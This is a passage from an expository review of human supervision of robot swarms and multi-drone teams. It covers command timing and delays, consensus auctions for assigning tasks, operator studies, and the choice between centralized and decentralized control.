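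This directly supports part of the idea, since swarms with fewer interruptions held together better. The evidence that waiting helps the mission is indirect, because the better-connected swarms in the delay condition found fewer targets. Nobody told participants how long to wait, and the delay that made them wait also left them with outdated information. In the predictive condition, people found about as many targets as they did without delay while giving nine fewer commands, so the longer waits seem to have done little harm to the search and freed some of the operator's attention. To test the claim, an experiment would have to give people up-to-date information and vary only the time they must leave between commands.

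Timing also mattered for the command that kept the swarm together. It made robots move sideways to adjust their spacing, so their neighbours had more trouble estimating their headings. Operators who applied it after most of their heading commands had better-connected swarms that strayed farther from the ordered course. Those who seldom applied it got the swarm to agree on a heading after 74 per cent of their commands, but covered less ground. Both groups found about the same number of targets. How long an operator should wait therefore depends on whether the next task needs an accurate course or a compact swarm.

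### Late and misread commands

A delay also makes a well-timed command arrive too late. Suppose the operator in the one-coordinate illustration sends the command at the ideal moment, after 5.1 seconds, but it takes 10 seconds to arrive. By then the formation is at 7.8, and it doesn't get back to 4 until about 51 seconds after setting off. An operator who knows about the delay should send the command as soon as the formation sets off, so that it takes effect after 10 seconds and the formation reaches 4 after 41 seconds.

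When robots misread commands, they don't do what the operator means. In *Robotic Swarm Connectivity with Human Operation and Bandwidth Limitations*, Nunnally, Walker and colleagues studied this by having 25 people each guide 30 simulated robots by clicking on a point for them to head towards. Each robot misjudged the direction by a random error with a standard deviation of 60 degrees, then averaged its heading with those of neighbours within four metres.

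Averaging reduces these errors if the robots stay in contact. When all 30 have equal influence, the standard deviation of the shared error is about 60/√30, or 11 degrees. If the swarm splits into two groups of 15 before the robots agree, each group's error has a standard deviation of about 15 degrees, and the groups' headings will typically differ by about 20 degrees. At half a metre per second, two groups that set off side by side would be about ten metres apart after a minute, well out of contact and heading for different places, even though every robot received the command and tried to carry it out.

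The experimenters warned participants that issuing a new command before the robots agreed could break up the swarm. Yet people who gave more commands had better-connected swarms, the opposite of the pattern in the latency experiment. These frequent commanders tended to click on points close to the swarm's centre, which pulled the robots together. Such commands repair the damage that changes of heading cause. The rule "wait before the next command" is therefore too simple, because the benefit of waiting depends on how the next command affects the links between robots.

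The finding is a correlation, and people chose their own strategies. The connectivity measure covered only the largest group, provided it included more than half the robots, so a swarm that had left some robots behind could still score well.

### Commands that reach only part of the team

When only some robots receive a command, the result depends on how long those robots keep following it. Suppose 40 drones, all in contact with one another, are heading at 0 degrees. The operator orders them to turn to 90, but only 25 receive the order. If those 25 turn to 90 and then go back to averaging, the flock settles on 25 × 90 / 40, or about 56 degrees.

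If the drones remember the ordered heading and give it as much weight as the headings of all 40 drones combined, 25 of them settle at 73 degrees and the other 15 at 28. The flock splits, and once the groups lose contact, each flies the last order it received. Giving the remembered order more weight protects a team against a drone with jammed steering, but it makes a command that only some drones receive more harmful. Teams that share out tasks by auction have a similar problem. If the operator moves a site from aircraft 4 to aircraft 2 and only aircraft 2 gets the message, both will fly there.

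Designers can reduce this risk by numbering commands and having every robot pass on the newest one it has, so that the command reaches every robot still connected. The command can also include a start time so that all the robots switch together. If 40 drones in single file relay messages ten times a second, a command entering at one end takes 3.9 seconds to reach the other, so a start time four seconds ahead would be just enough.

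How long an operator should wait for a command to take effect depends on how it spreads through the swarm. In an example from Sycara, a swarm took 20 rounds to adopt a leader's heading when each robot copied it directly, and 4,000 when the robots averaged headings. An operator who has learned how long to wait with one swarm could be wrong by a factor of 200 with another.

The order in which robots update affects what they agree on. Suppose two robots have headings of 0 and 26 degrees, and each repeatedly turns to the average of the two. If they update together, both turn to 13. If the robot at 0 always goes first, it turns to 13, the other then averages 13 and 26 and turns to 19.5, and they end up agreeing on about 17.3. In the abstract of a doctoral thesis published by Carnegie Mellon University, Nagavalli describes an attack that uses this effect to shift the value the entire swarm agrees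 on by changing only the timing of some robots' updates.

### Waiting when delay is dangerous

The definition of neglect benevolence depends on the measure of performance, and the fastest choice is not always the safest. Suppose the valley beyond 5 metres in the one-coordinate illustration is mined. A formation commanded at once approaches 4 metres from below and never goes past it. If the operator waits for the ideal moment, the formation will reach 5 metres just 1.8 seconds after that moment without a command, so a brief distraction would take it into the minefield. Here the operator should command the formation at once and accept the 37 seconds.

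When a team is heading towards a hazard, the operator can wait no longer than the time until the team reaches it, minus the time the command takes to arrive and the time the team needs to turn. If a flock is flying at 15 metres per second towards a ridge 300 metres away and needs eight seconds to turn, an operator with no communication delay has 12 seconds to spare. With the delays in the latency experiment, the operator has no time to spare. The picture showing the flock 300 metres away is 10 seconds old, so the flock is now 150 metres away, and even a command sent immediately would arrive only as the flock reached the ridge.

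Intervening too soon can also harm the team, but the team may be able to recover. Drones that have split up can usually regroup, unlike drones that have hit a ridge. If the team is in no danger and its state is still improving, waiting is the better default. The operator also needs an emergency stop for hazards that leave no time to turn.

It can be hard to tell whether a team is still improving. When robots with failed motors held back Bjerknes and Winfield's swarm, the swarm usually freed itself eventually, but not always. A flock following a jammed drone would appear to settle while its course got worse.

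Nagavalli and colleagues argue that people have limited ability to estimate the best moment to intervene, and that software should calculate it for them. The software needs a good model of the team and an up-to-date record of its state. A jammed drone or an unexpected wind would make the model wrong, and the software could then give an exact time that is no use to the operator.

An aid also has to take over the part of the job that people find hard. Li and colleagues asked 21 participants to steer ten simulated robots past obstacles by planning a sequence of behaviours, such as flocking north for a few seconds and then gathering. Eleven of them had a planning aid that could choose the best behaviours, but only after the participant had decided how long each should last. They used it for only a quarter of their plans, and the two groups did not differ in how many maps they completed or how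 far the robots travelled. Frequent users did find shorter routes, but they had chosen to use the aid often and may simply have been better at the task.

*On Time-Optimal Behavior Scheduling of Robotic Swarms for Achieving Multiple Goals* (Nagavalli, Chakraborty and Sycara, 2017) describes an algorithm that chooses the order in which a swarm visits its goals and how long each behaviour lasts. It looks for the quickest schedule but guarantees only that the durations are locally optimal, meaning that small changes to them would not make the schedule quicker. The algorithm plans for known goals, which is easier than advising an operator whose goal has just changed.

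Simpler aids could work without a full model. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* suggests estimating a swarm's current neglect benevolence from the time since the last command, how accurately the swarm is following the ordered direction, and how well it is holding together. An operator's screen could show these measures alongside the age of the displayed data and the number of robots that have confirmed the last command. If there is a hazard ahead, a countdown of the time left to send an effective command would be more useful than an estimate of the best time to send it.

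## Commanding tasks and goals instead of vehicles

A flock has no list of jobs, so its operator can only influence it through its rules, its surroundings or a few of its members. The six aircraft that bid for ten photography sites work from a list, so their operator can add a site, remove one or raise its priority, and the aircraft work out which of them visits each site. These are goal-level commands, which name a task, area or priority and leave the team to divide the work. They save the operator from routing each vehicle, but the team may carry them out in ways the operator doesn't expect.

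### The consensus-based bundle algorithm

Much of the research on goal-level command uses the consensus-based bundle algorithm, an auction that Choi, Brunet and How (2009) introduced in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*. Bertuccelli, Choi and colleagues (2009) describe its steps in *Real-Time Multi-UAV Task Assignment in Dynamic and Uncertain Environments*. Each vehicle keeps a bundle, a list of its planned tasks in the order it added them, and a route that visits them. It also records the highest known bid for each task and which vehicle made it.

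In the first phase, each vehicle calculates how much each task would add to the score of its route if it put the task at the best point. It adds the task with the largest gain to its bundle, as long as that gain beats the highest bid on record, and enters the gain as its own bid. It repeats this until its bundle is full or it can win no more tasks.

In the second phase, neighbouring vehicles exchange their records, with time stamps to show which information is newer. The vehicle with the highest bid keeps the task. A vehicle that loses a task also drops every task it added after that one, because it calculated the gains from those tasks for a route that included the lost task. The two phases alternate until nothing changes.

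Suppose two vehicles drive along a straight road at one kilometre a minute. Vehicle 1 is at kilometre 5 and vehicle 2 is at kilometre 12. Sites A, B and C are at kilometres 9, 11 and 0. Each site is worth 100 points now and loses 10 per cent of its remaining value each minute, so a vehicle that arrives after t minutes earns 100 × 0.9ᵗ.

| Bids | Site A | Site B | Site C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle 1, first round | 65.6 | 53.1 | 16.7 |
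| Vehicle 2, first round | 72.9 | 90.0 | 28.2 |
| Vehicle 1, second round | none | none | 59.0 |

In the first round, vehicle 1 plans to visit A after 4 minutes, B after 6 and C after 17. Vehicle 2 plans to visit B after 1 minute, A after 3 and C after 12, and it outbids vehicle 1 on all three. Vehicle 1 then starts again with an empty route. It still can't win A or B, but it can now drive straight to C, which is five minutes away. Its bid for C rises from 16.7 to 59, and vehicle 2 gives C up. Vehicle 1 drives west to C, and vehicle 2 visits B and then A. If vehicle 1 had kept its old bid, vehicle 2 would have taken all three sites.

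Choi and colleagues proved that the algorithm settles on a conflict-free assignment, in which no two vehicles have the same task. The proof requires that adding other tasks to a vehicle's bundle never makes a task more valuable. The points in this example meet that condition, but a mission in which photographs of both ends of a bridge are worth far more than twice a photograph of one end would not. The vehicles' network must also be connected, so that each vehicle's messages can reach all the others, through relays if necessary.

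According to Bertuccelli and colleagues, the result is guaranteed to score at least half as much as the best possible assignment, and in tests it reached about 93 per cent. The assignment is also guaranteed to be free of conflicts, even when the vehicles have different information. But it can still be poor if a vehicle's estimates are wrong, as with the aircraft that halved its fuel estimates and won a site it should have lost.

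### How one new site turns another vehicle round

Suppose the operator adds an urgent site, D, worth 300 points, at kilometre 14 before the two vehicles have gone far, and the vehicles run the whole auction again. Vehicle 2 is two minutes from D and wins it with a bid of 243. It now plans to visit D first and would reach A after seven minutes instead of three, so its bid for A falls from 72.9 to 47.8. Vehicle 1 now wins A with its bid of 65.6. It was heading west to C, but it turns round and drives east, so C has to wait 13 minutes instead of five.

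The operator added a site next to vehicle 2, and vehicle 1, nine kilometres away, reversed direction. Neither vehicle was faulty. Vehicle 1 turned because vehicle 2's bid had dropped, so an operator looking only at vehicle 1 would find no reason for the turn.

The new plan isn't the best either. It scores about 393 points, compared with 409 if vehicle 1 had carried on to C and vehicle 2 had visited D, B and A. Vehicle 1 took A first because A was worth the most by itself, although going there meant losing more than half the value of C. The operator can't order vehicle 1 to keep going, but can get the same result by raising the value of C to 300. Vehicle 1 then bids 177 for C and drives there.

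A variant of the algorithm avoids many such upsets. It takes in new tasks quickly without fully reallocating the existing ones, according to *Decentralizing Coordination in Open Vehicle Fleets for Scalable and Dynamic Task Allocation* (2024). If the two vehicles had kept their sites and bid only for D, vehicle 2 would have won it and vehicle 1 would have continued to C, which is the best plan in this case. But a new task sometimes makes the old assignments a poor choice, and a team that keeps them will miss the better plan.

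Assignments can also change when nobody has added a task. Suppose a drone is halfway between two targets, and noisy sensor readings make first one and then the other look more important. If it replans after every reading, it may turn back and forth and reach neither. Bertuccelli and colleagues call this churning, and point out that a team that reacts immediately to every reading is following the noise. They also expect constant reassignment to increase human error, and propose a way of scoring tasks that is less sensitive to noise.

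### What lost messages do to an auction

The proof of a conflict-free result assumes that messages arrive. If vehicle 2 in the three-site auction never receives vehicle 1's second bid for C, it still lists its own bid of 28.2 as the highest. After visiting B and A, it therefore drives nine kilometres west to a site that vehicle 1 reached seven minutes earlier. A lost message can also leave a site unvisited. If vehicle 1 later gives up C for something more valuable and vehicle 2 doesn't receive that message, vehicle 2 still lists C as taken.

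Another practical weakness of the original algorithm is that all the vehicles must stay synchronized. *Asynchronous Decentralized Task Allocation for Dynamic Environments* (Johnson, Ponda and colleagues, 2011) extends a version in which vehicles can process messages whenever they arrive. *Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus for Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2026) keeps the step in which each robot builds a bundle of tasks, but events in the mission trigger the exchange that settles conflicts.

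Allocation methods that do not require robots to keep in step still need messages. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (Lott and Honary, 2026) compared six allocation methods on 500 simulated layouts with ten targets, each under 25 communication conditions. As communication worsened, the asynchronous bundle algorithm and two other methods could no longer reliably produce stable, usable allocations before the robots set off. Two methods remained reliable in every condition tested. In one, each robot uses a standard matching procedure to work out the whole team's assignment for itself. In the other, each robot predicts what some of its teammates will do, then exchanges plans to resolve conflicts.

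Robots can also repeat work when the allocation was sound. In Lott and Honary's simulation, a robot removes a target from its list when it visits the target or receives a report that a teammate is there. If the report is lost, both robots go to the target. The simulation had no human operators, but an operator would need to know whether a disputed assignment or a lost report had sent two robots to the same place. Running the auction again could fix a disputed assignment, but after a lost report, robots that still list the target as unvisited would bid for it again.

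### Search tasks, "what if" queries and schedules

The most thorough tests of goal-level command with people used OPS-USERS (Onboard Planning System for UxVs Supporting Expeditionary Reconnaissance and Surveillance), a simulated mission in which one operator supervises a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles. As Cummings, How and colleagues describe in *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, the operator and a central planner in the ground station decide which tasks to approve. The vehicles then use the bundle algorithm to decide which vehicle does each one. They can swap tasks without asking the operator and carry on with the approved tasks if they lose contact with the ground.

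The main screen is a map that shades areas where undiscovered targets might be, and a timeline shows upcoming events. If the operator thinks the vehicles are neglecting an area, they right-click on it to create a search task with a priority and a time window. When the vehicles find a target, the operator identifies it as hostile, friendly or unknown. The operator must also approve every weapon launch.

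When the central planner finds a schedule that it predicts will score at least 10 per cent higher than the current one, a button turns green and flashes. The button opens a second screen that shows the current schedule, the planner's proposal and a working copy that the operator can change, side by side. Each schedule appears as a shape that fills with colour according to how much area the vehicles would search and what share of the high-, medium- and low-priority tasks they would do, so the best plan has the fullest shape.

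The operator can ask "what if" by dragging an unassigned task into a triangle in the middle of the screen. The planner tries to fit the task in and redraws the working copy of the schedule. If there is not enough time or fuel, or if more important tasks take precedence, the task pops back out. The vehicles' plans don't change until the operator accepts a schedule.

This screen would not have prepared an operator for vehicle 1 turning around on the road. It is designed to show which tasks the team will do, not which vehicle will do them, so if the operator had dragged D into the triangle, the working copy would only have shown all four sites as covered. That saves effort when the division of work doesn't matter to the operator. When it does matter, a preview of which vehicles would change direction and which tasks would wait longer would help.

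### What human guidance added

Cummings and colleagues then tested how much the operator contributes. Each participant supervised a helicopter drone, a fixed-wing drone, an uncrewed boat and an armed aircraft, which searched for moving targets, tracked them and attacked hostile ones. After about half an hour of training, they each did three ten-minute missions. The software prompted them to consider a new schedule every 30, 45 or 120 seconds, depending on the mission. The planner could have offered one every ten seconds, but the experimenters delayed its proposals to keep the intervals fixed.

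For comparison, one person played a perfectly obedient operator in 27 missions, who accepted every proposed schedule, usually within half a second, and never created a search task unprompted.

| Measure | Cooperative participants compared with the obedient operator |
|---|---|
| Area searched | Up to 30 per cent more with prompts every 30 or 45 seconds, but no reliable difference at 120 seconds |
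| Targets found | More than 20 per cent more at every interval, and up to 50 per cent more |
| Time that found targets stayed tracked | No measurable gain (the planner managed 79 to 99 per cent) |
| Hostile targets neutralized | No difference |

The participants helped most with deciding where to search. The vehicles planned their searches only four waypoints ahead, because the amount of computation grows exponentially with path length. A vehicle could therefore overlook a promising area on the far side of the map, and an operator could place a search task there. Tracking depends on calculating when each target needs another visit, which the planner did well. Neutralizing a target followed fixed rules once the operator had identified it.

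The advantage in area searched disappeared at 120 seconds because the obedient operator's results improved. Vehicles search when they have no other task. When the operator approves new tasks less often, tracking and attack tasks are delayed longer, so the vehicles have more time to search.

The table covers only nine of the 31 participants. Cummings and colleagues left out the other 22, who had ignored the planner's prompts or followed them only some of the time, because the nine performed better. The results therefore show what good, cooperative operators can add, not what an average operator would add. If the nine found 50 per cent more targets than the obedient operator and the other 22 found about 20 per cent fewer, the 31 participants together would have had no advantage.

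Using a single person for comparison is less of a problem than it sounds, since an operator who always agrees makes few decisions that could vary from person to person. It matters more that this person differed in two ways from the nine, who changed about 30 per cent of the planner's schedules and could also create search tasks whenever they liked. The experiment therefore can't separate the value of the "what if" screen from that of marking places on a map. A planner that searched further ahead might also have left less for people to improve.

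Cummings and colleagues limit the conclusion to narrow conditions in which the vehicles could not be destroyed and the planner did not have to deal with uncertainty about their health or whether they would complete their tasks.

### Operators who ignored the prompts

*The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Cummings, Clare and Hart, 2010) describes what happened to the other participants. Operators who ignored the planner's requests and replanned rapidly on their own schedule increased their workload and reduced what the vehicles achieved. They also tended to have more negative attitudes to uncrewed aircraft. People with video-game experience worked with the planner more and did better.

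In a decentralized team, replanning too often takes up the vehicles' time as well as the operator's. Every approved schedule sends the vehicles back to bidding, and new jobs take time away from searching. The experiment does not show that ignoring the prompts caused the poor results, because participants were not assigned to ignore them. An operator who dislikes the system may ignore the prompts and also use the rest of it badly. Cummings, Clare and Hart suggest using these findings to select and train operators. Training seems the safer use, because the link with attitudes could have several causes.

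Southern (2010) reports in *Human-Guided Management of Collaborating Unmanned Vehicles in Degraded Communication Environments* that participants also did worse when prompted every 30 seconds than every 45 or 120. During the missions, they received chat messages identifying certain unknown targets as hostile or friendly. They acted on these messages correctly about 70 per cent of the time at the longer intervals, but only about 40 per cent at 30 seconds. Until someone relabels a target, the vehicles keep tracking it if it is friendly and can't attack it if it is hostile.

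### Changing what the planner optimizes

Some operators in these studies felt they were working with a "black box". A planner ranks schedules by an objective function, a formula that adds up what its designers chose to value. If the operator values something else, the planner's choices look foolish even when it calculates correctly. In *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, Clare, Cummings and colleagues tested letting operators change the formula during a mission.

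The study used five goals: covering area, carrying out the operator's own search and loiter tasks, tracking targets, destroying hostile targets and saving fuel. A selected goal had a weight of 1 in the formula, and unselected goals had a weight of 0.05. The exception was destroying hostile targets, which had a weight of zero when unselected so that the vehicles could not plan an attack the operator had not chosen. Thirty participants used one of three versions of the interface. One had a fixed formula, another let the operator choose one goal at a time, and the third let them choose any combination.

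Each participant did two 20-minute missions. In one, the instructions stayed the same throughout. In the other, they changed every five minutes, for example from "cover as much area as possible" to "track all targets closely".

Overall performance did not differ reliably between the three versions. People who could tick several goals were the most confident and rated their own performance highest. They also answered questions about the mission more accurately, though their lead over the fixed-formula group narrowly missed statistical significance. Changing the formula did not measurably increase workload.

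Participants who could choose only one goal at a time had mixed results. They found more targets in the first five minutes of the changing mission, when the instructions gave searching the highest priority. But they changed the formula an average of 28 times per mission, compared with 12 for people who could tick several goals. Three of the single-goal participants destroyed a hostile target while the rules forbade it, and nobody in the other groups did. Clare and colleagues suspect that the frequent switching made errors more likely. People with several priorities have to keep adjusting an interface that accepts only one.

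The new controls also created a new source of confusion. When an operator selected area coverage, the vehicles followed their own search patterns and ignored the operator's search tasks, so they would not go to a place the operator then marked on the map. This may explain some of the complaints, such as that of a participant in the one-goal group who could not understand why the planner left tasks unassigned while vehicles seemed idle.

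One participant who could select several goals still wrote, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things." Operators can set weights to specify what they want, but this does not show them why the planner left out a particular task. The reason might be fuel, time, a higher-priority job or the weights themselves, and each calls for a different response. To address the complaint, the screen would have to show which constraint kept the task off the schedule and, ideally, the smallest change that would put it back.

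### When the network slows down

Goal-level commands have to travel through the same network as the vehicles' bids. To test how delays affect OPS-USERS, Southern ran 3,780 simulated missions with a computer model in place of the operator. The model took as long over each decision as the earlier participants had, and changed 32 per cent of the planner's schedules. When communication was perfect, its results were much like those of real people.

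The missions used three networks. In the first, every vehicle could communicate with every other and with the ground station. In the second, the vehicles formed two groups, each with direct links to the ground. The third was a ring in which messages passed from one member to the next. Each link delayed messages by 0 to 10 seconds.

Any delay reduced the area searched and the number of targets found by about 2 to 4 per cent, but longer delays did not reduce them further. Vehicles can search without instructions, so they lost only some coordination with their neighbours. Delays affected attacks much more, and a 10-second delay lowered the share of hostile targets destroyed by about 15 percentage points. An attack needs a report of the target, the operator's identification, an approved schedule, an auction and finally permission to fire, and every step except the identification itself depends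 on messages.

The ring made the problem worse, because a message from the ground could need four links to reach the last vehicle. With a 10-second delay on each link, that takes 40 seconds of a ten-minute mission. As the delay rose from 0 to 10 seconds, time spent tracking targets fell by about 15 per cent in the ring, compared with about 4 per cent in the other two networks. The two-group network did about as well as the full one with far fewer links, probably because every vehicle could still communicate directly with the ground.

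Southern also looked for evidence that the operator could make up for delays by replanning more often, and found none. But the modelled operator behaved the same way whether messages took no time or ten seconds. Real operators tend to change their behaviour when there is a delay, as in Walker's search experiment, where they gave fewer commands. They might also find better strategies, such as approving likely attack tasks early.

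### Orders in ordinary language

An operator could also state a goal aloud, and a language model could turn it into entries on the task list for the vehicles to bid on as usual. But ordinary orders leave things out. Suppose the list holds only the original three sites, and the operator of the two road vehicles says to do C first. This could mean that no vehicle may visit another site until one has reached C. Vehicle 2 would then have to wait beside B until the fifth minute, delaying both of its visits by four minutes. Or it could mean that C is the most important site, in which case vehicle 1 would drive to C and vehicle 2 could start at once.

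Software can catch some mistaken orders before any vehicle moves. It can reject a site that is not on the map or a route through a forbidden area, and the planner can test whether the vehicles can meet a deadline, as it does for a "what if" query. These checks catch impossible orders, but not possible orders that the operator never gave. If speech recognition mistakes "C" for "D" and both are real sites, only the operator can catch the error. That is more likely if the screen highlights the site on the map than if it repeats the order as a sentence.

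Asking the operator to confirm is a weak safeguard if confirming becomes a habit. The obedient operator in the MIT experiment approved schedules in under half a second, which is too fast to check anything. A system could ask only when an order has two readings that would send vehicles to different places, and show both readings. Weapons need a stricter rule. A vague order to "deal with" a vehicle should never change the weight on destroying targets, which OPS-USERS keeps at zero until the operator selects it.

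In the design that Strobel and colleagues proposed, every robot has its own language model. If each model interpreted an order separately, one might take "first" to mean earliest and another to mean most important, and the vehicles' bids would no longer be comparable. It would be safer to translate the order into a task list once, let the operator check it, and send every vehicle the same list with the same values.

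Even correct translation would not prevent surprises like the one on the road. An order to add D as an urgent site is clear, but it still makes vehicle 1 turn round. To warn the operator, the software would have to simulate the auction before sending the order and report that vehicle 1 would turn round and C would wait 13 minutes instead of five.

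## Whether a person can keep effective control of a decentralized team

Instead of warning operators that an auction can produce surprising results, a designer could replace it with one central planner that assigns every site. Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich (2026), of the German Aerospace Center (DLR), recommend central control for "mission-critical" operations in *Centralized Control Architecture for Mission-Critical Unmanned x Systems Swarms*. In these missions, such as search and rescue or combat, failure could cause deaths, damage critical infrastructure or lose a strategic advantage. Their paper is the fullest recent case against using decentralized teams in such missions.

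### The argument for central control

Their argument has five premises:

1. In mission-critical operations, people must act fast and mistakes are very costly, so commanders need to understand what the machines are doing and be able to override them.
2. The best way to do this is to have an operator who watches the system continuously and can intervene in real time.
3. The behaviour of a decentralized team emerges from many local interactions, so an operator struggles to understand it or change it in real time.
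4. A central controller has data from every machine. It can plan for the whole team, give reasons for its decisions and take the operator's orders at a single point.
5. Designers can make up for the weaknesses of a central controller with backup controllers and mesh networks, which give messages several possible routes.

Anyone who accepts all five has good reason to prefer central control. But the argument depends heavily on the claim that people must supervise the team in real time, because Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich accept that people can supervise decentralized teams in other ways. An operator can review the team's work from time to time and change its future behaviour, or set limits before the mission starts.

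They also rate three designs on six measures. "Human integration" means how easily a person can understand and influence the system.

| Measure | Centralized | Decentralized | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | High | Medium | High |
| Fault tolerance | Medium, with backups and mesh networks | High | High |
| Predictability | High | Low | Medium |
| Human integration | High | Low | Low |
| Adaptability | High | Low | High |
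| Robustness to communication problems | Medium, with backups and mesh networks | High | High |

Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich claim in their abstract that centralized designs with these additions outperform the alternatives on every measure, but their ratings put decentralized teams ahead on fault tolerance and communication even after the additions. Someone who cares most about jamming could read the table as a case for decentralizing. The ratings are qualitative, and the researchers describe them as general trends in comparative studies and case analyses. They ran no experiment of their own.

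Decentralized teams are harder to understand than centrally controlled ones in some respects. Central planning software can give the same result every time it receives the same data, which helps engineers test it and investigate accidents. Five robots that average their headings also settle on the same course from the same starting headings, but only if the same messages arrive in the same order, which nobody can arrange in the field. A central controller keeps one complete record, while a decentralized team's records are scattered across its members.

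However, a central planner can be hard to understand too. Its plan for fifty vehicles may rest on thousands of comparisons between possible schedules, too many for an operator to follow. Reproducible results help an engineer who has time to study them more than they help an operator who has ten seconds.

Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich also worry that the operator of a decentralized team would have to deal with individual machines, and would lose track of the whole team while switching between it and them. This worry does not fit swarms well, because their operators usually command the group as a whole. It is more justified when something goes wrong and the operator has to find a single faulty drone, such as one with a jammed rudder.

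### How many robots one person can supervise

Kolling and colleagues classify ways of controlling robot teams by how the operator's effort grows with the number of robots, much as computer scientists classify algorithms. When one command serves the whole team, the effort is constant, or O(1). When each robot needs separate attention, the effort grows in proportion to the number of robots, or O(n). When the operator must also manage how the robots affect one another, as when several push a box together, the effort grows faster than the number of robots.

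If each check or command takes an operator five seconds and has to be repeated every minute, the operator has time for 12. An operator who has to check each robot can therefore manage 12 robots. One who has to check every pair to prevent collisions can manage only five, since five robots form 10 pairs and six form 15. One who gives a single command to a flock needs five seconds a minute whether the flock has 40 drones or 400.

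The flock loses this advantage if it splits. Directing six groups to different places takes 30 seconds of the operator's time each minute, and with more than 12 groups there is not enough time. Kolling and colleagues say more generally that once an operator has to divide a swarm or command its parts separately, the effort is between O(1) and O(n), or worse.

These classes do not favour decentralized over central control, because the operator's effort stays constant when software handles the interactions between robots, and a central planner can do that too. They do count against designs in which a person handles the vehicles one by one. In simulations of such designs, Cummings and Mitchell estimated in 2008 that one person could manage about five uncrewed combat aircraft. Cummings and Guerlain had found that one person could manage up to 12 Tomahawk missiles, which flew themselves and needed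 a person only for decisions about the mission.

If the operator gives the team tasks instead of directing individual vehicles, workload should depend on the number of tasks. Clare and Cummings reported in 2011 that doubling the task load of people supervising a decentralized team raised their workload by only about half, and that it never came close to unmanageable. In theory, one person could then supervise any number of vehicles, as long as the team produced a manageable number of tasks.

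That condition is hard to meet, because larger teams usually produce more tasks. A fault detector that wrongly flags 2 per cent of working robots will show about two false alarms at any moment in a team of 100 and eight in a team of 400, and each alarm the operator has to check is a task. The 2011 result also covers only one doubling of the number of tasks. If every further doubling raised workload by half, an operator working at 30 per cent of capacity would reach the limit after three doublings, with eight times as many tasks.

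In *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) measured the workload of a commander supervising a much larger team in field exercises at US military urban training sites. The exercises were part of OFFSET, a swarm tactics programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The commander's estimated workload often exceeded the overload threshold, but the commander still completed the missions. One person can therefore command about a hundred robots in realistic conditions, though with little spare capacity. The study provides less evidence about whether an overloaded commander would notice an unexpected fault.

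Changes in team size during a mission also affect the operator. In the drone-watching experiments by Hunt and colleagues, people tended to rate their workload as the same or lower when the group had just grown by two or four drones, compared with when its size had not changed. Hunt and colleagues suggest adding robots gradually to ease operators in, and say that large changes could "shock" operators out of the workload left over from an earlier busy period. Such shocks seem unwise, since viewers in the experiments became less accurate when the group suddenly grew by eight or more drones, and some described feeling stressed or panicked. Hunt and colleagues also point out that operators in real missions would spend more time assigning tasks and handling new problems than watching for missing drones.

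None of this suggests that real-time supervision is reliable under central control. Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich themselves note that people struggle to stay alert while passively watching an automated system, and that a sudden emergency then sharply raises their workload. They sensibly recommend giving the operator a more active role, so a central controller doesn't solve the problem by itself. An operator who has watched a planner work correctly for three hours may be as slow to spot its first bad decision as someone watching a flock.

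### When the link to the controller fails

Enloe, in *Designing for Doctrine*, reaches the opposite conclusion from Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich. Enloe, a US Air Force captain and engineer, argues that drones in a centrally controlled swarm are parts of a single machine that stops working when its communications fail. Pilots in a formation can still avoid one another and find their way home without a radio. Enloe wants each drone to be able to do the same, using its own navigation equipment, a map and simple rules for keeping its distance from the others.

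Enloe accepts that such a swarm would act less precisely, but argues that war does not always require precision. The essay is an opinion piece with no tests to support it, and its weakest point is that it treats imprecision as a minor drawback. A 200-metre error may make a surveillance drone miss a photograph, but it may make an armed drone hit a house.

Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich would answer that backups can keep a central controller working. How much backups help depends on what causes the failure. Suppose a controller has a 5 per cent chance of breaking down during a mission, and an enemy has a 10 per cent chance of jamming the whole team's frequencies. With one controller, the team loses central control in 14.5 per cent of missions. A backup reduces this to 10.2 per cent, and a third controller reduces it only to 10.0 per cent, because jamming cuts off all three. Mesh networks help when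 a hill or a broken radio blocks some links, but not when a jammer covers the entire area.

When the link fails, the operator loses real-time control whether the team is centralized or decentralized. Centrally controlled drones may then hover, land or continue with an outdated plan, while decentralized drones can go on coordinating. Whether that is an advantage depends on whether the operator would want the team to continue unsupervised. An operator probably would want this from drones mapping a flood, but many commanders would not want it from armed drones looking for new targets.

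### Hybrid designs

Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich also recommend letting vehicles make their own decisions within broad limits and delegating some of the central controller's authority. A central design with these features is close to a hybrid, in which a central planner sets the mission's goals and the vehicles work out the details. Yet they rate human integration as low in hybrid designs, the same as in fully decentralized teams, although in the text they write only that it is harder than under central control. OPS-USERS is a counterexample to the low rating. Software on the ground proposed tasks, the vehicles divided them by auction, and cooperative operators still found more targets than an operator who accepted every proposal.

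The paper ultimately describes the choice for mission-critical work as one between central and hybrid control, where the designer has to weigh fault tolerance and reliable communication against easier human oversight. This conclusion is more defensible than the one in its abstract.

A hybrid can fail in a way particular to hybrids when only part of the team loses contact. Suppose the central planner can no longer reach 15 of 40 drones. If it immediately gives their tasks to the other 25, two drones may visit the same site, because those 15 may still be working. If it never reassigns the tasks, any that belonged to crashed drones will not get done.

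Computer networks often handle a similar problem with leases. Each drone holds a task for a fixed time, such as five minutes, and the planner renews the lease while they are in contact. A drone that receives no renewal for five minutes gives up its task. The planner waits slightly longer, to allow for differences between their clocks, and then gives the task to another drone. This prevents two drones from doing the same task, but an urgent task may have to wait more than five minutes.

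The operator also needs to know which drones are following the central plan and which are acting on their own. Using the same icon for both would be misleading, because an order to "all drones" would reach only 25 of them. The display could mark each of the other 15 with the time since its last message and the time left on its lease.

### Limits set before the mission

Setting limits in advance is the form of supervision best suited to decentralized teams. The operator can forbid the drones from leaving an area, flying below a certain height, carrying out particular actions or continuing after a certain time. Each drone can obey these limits without radio contact. Enloe gives examples such as a cap on fuel use and an instruction to fly along a third country's border without crossing it.

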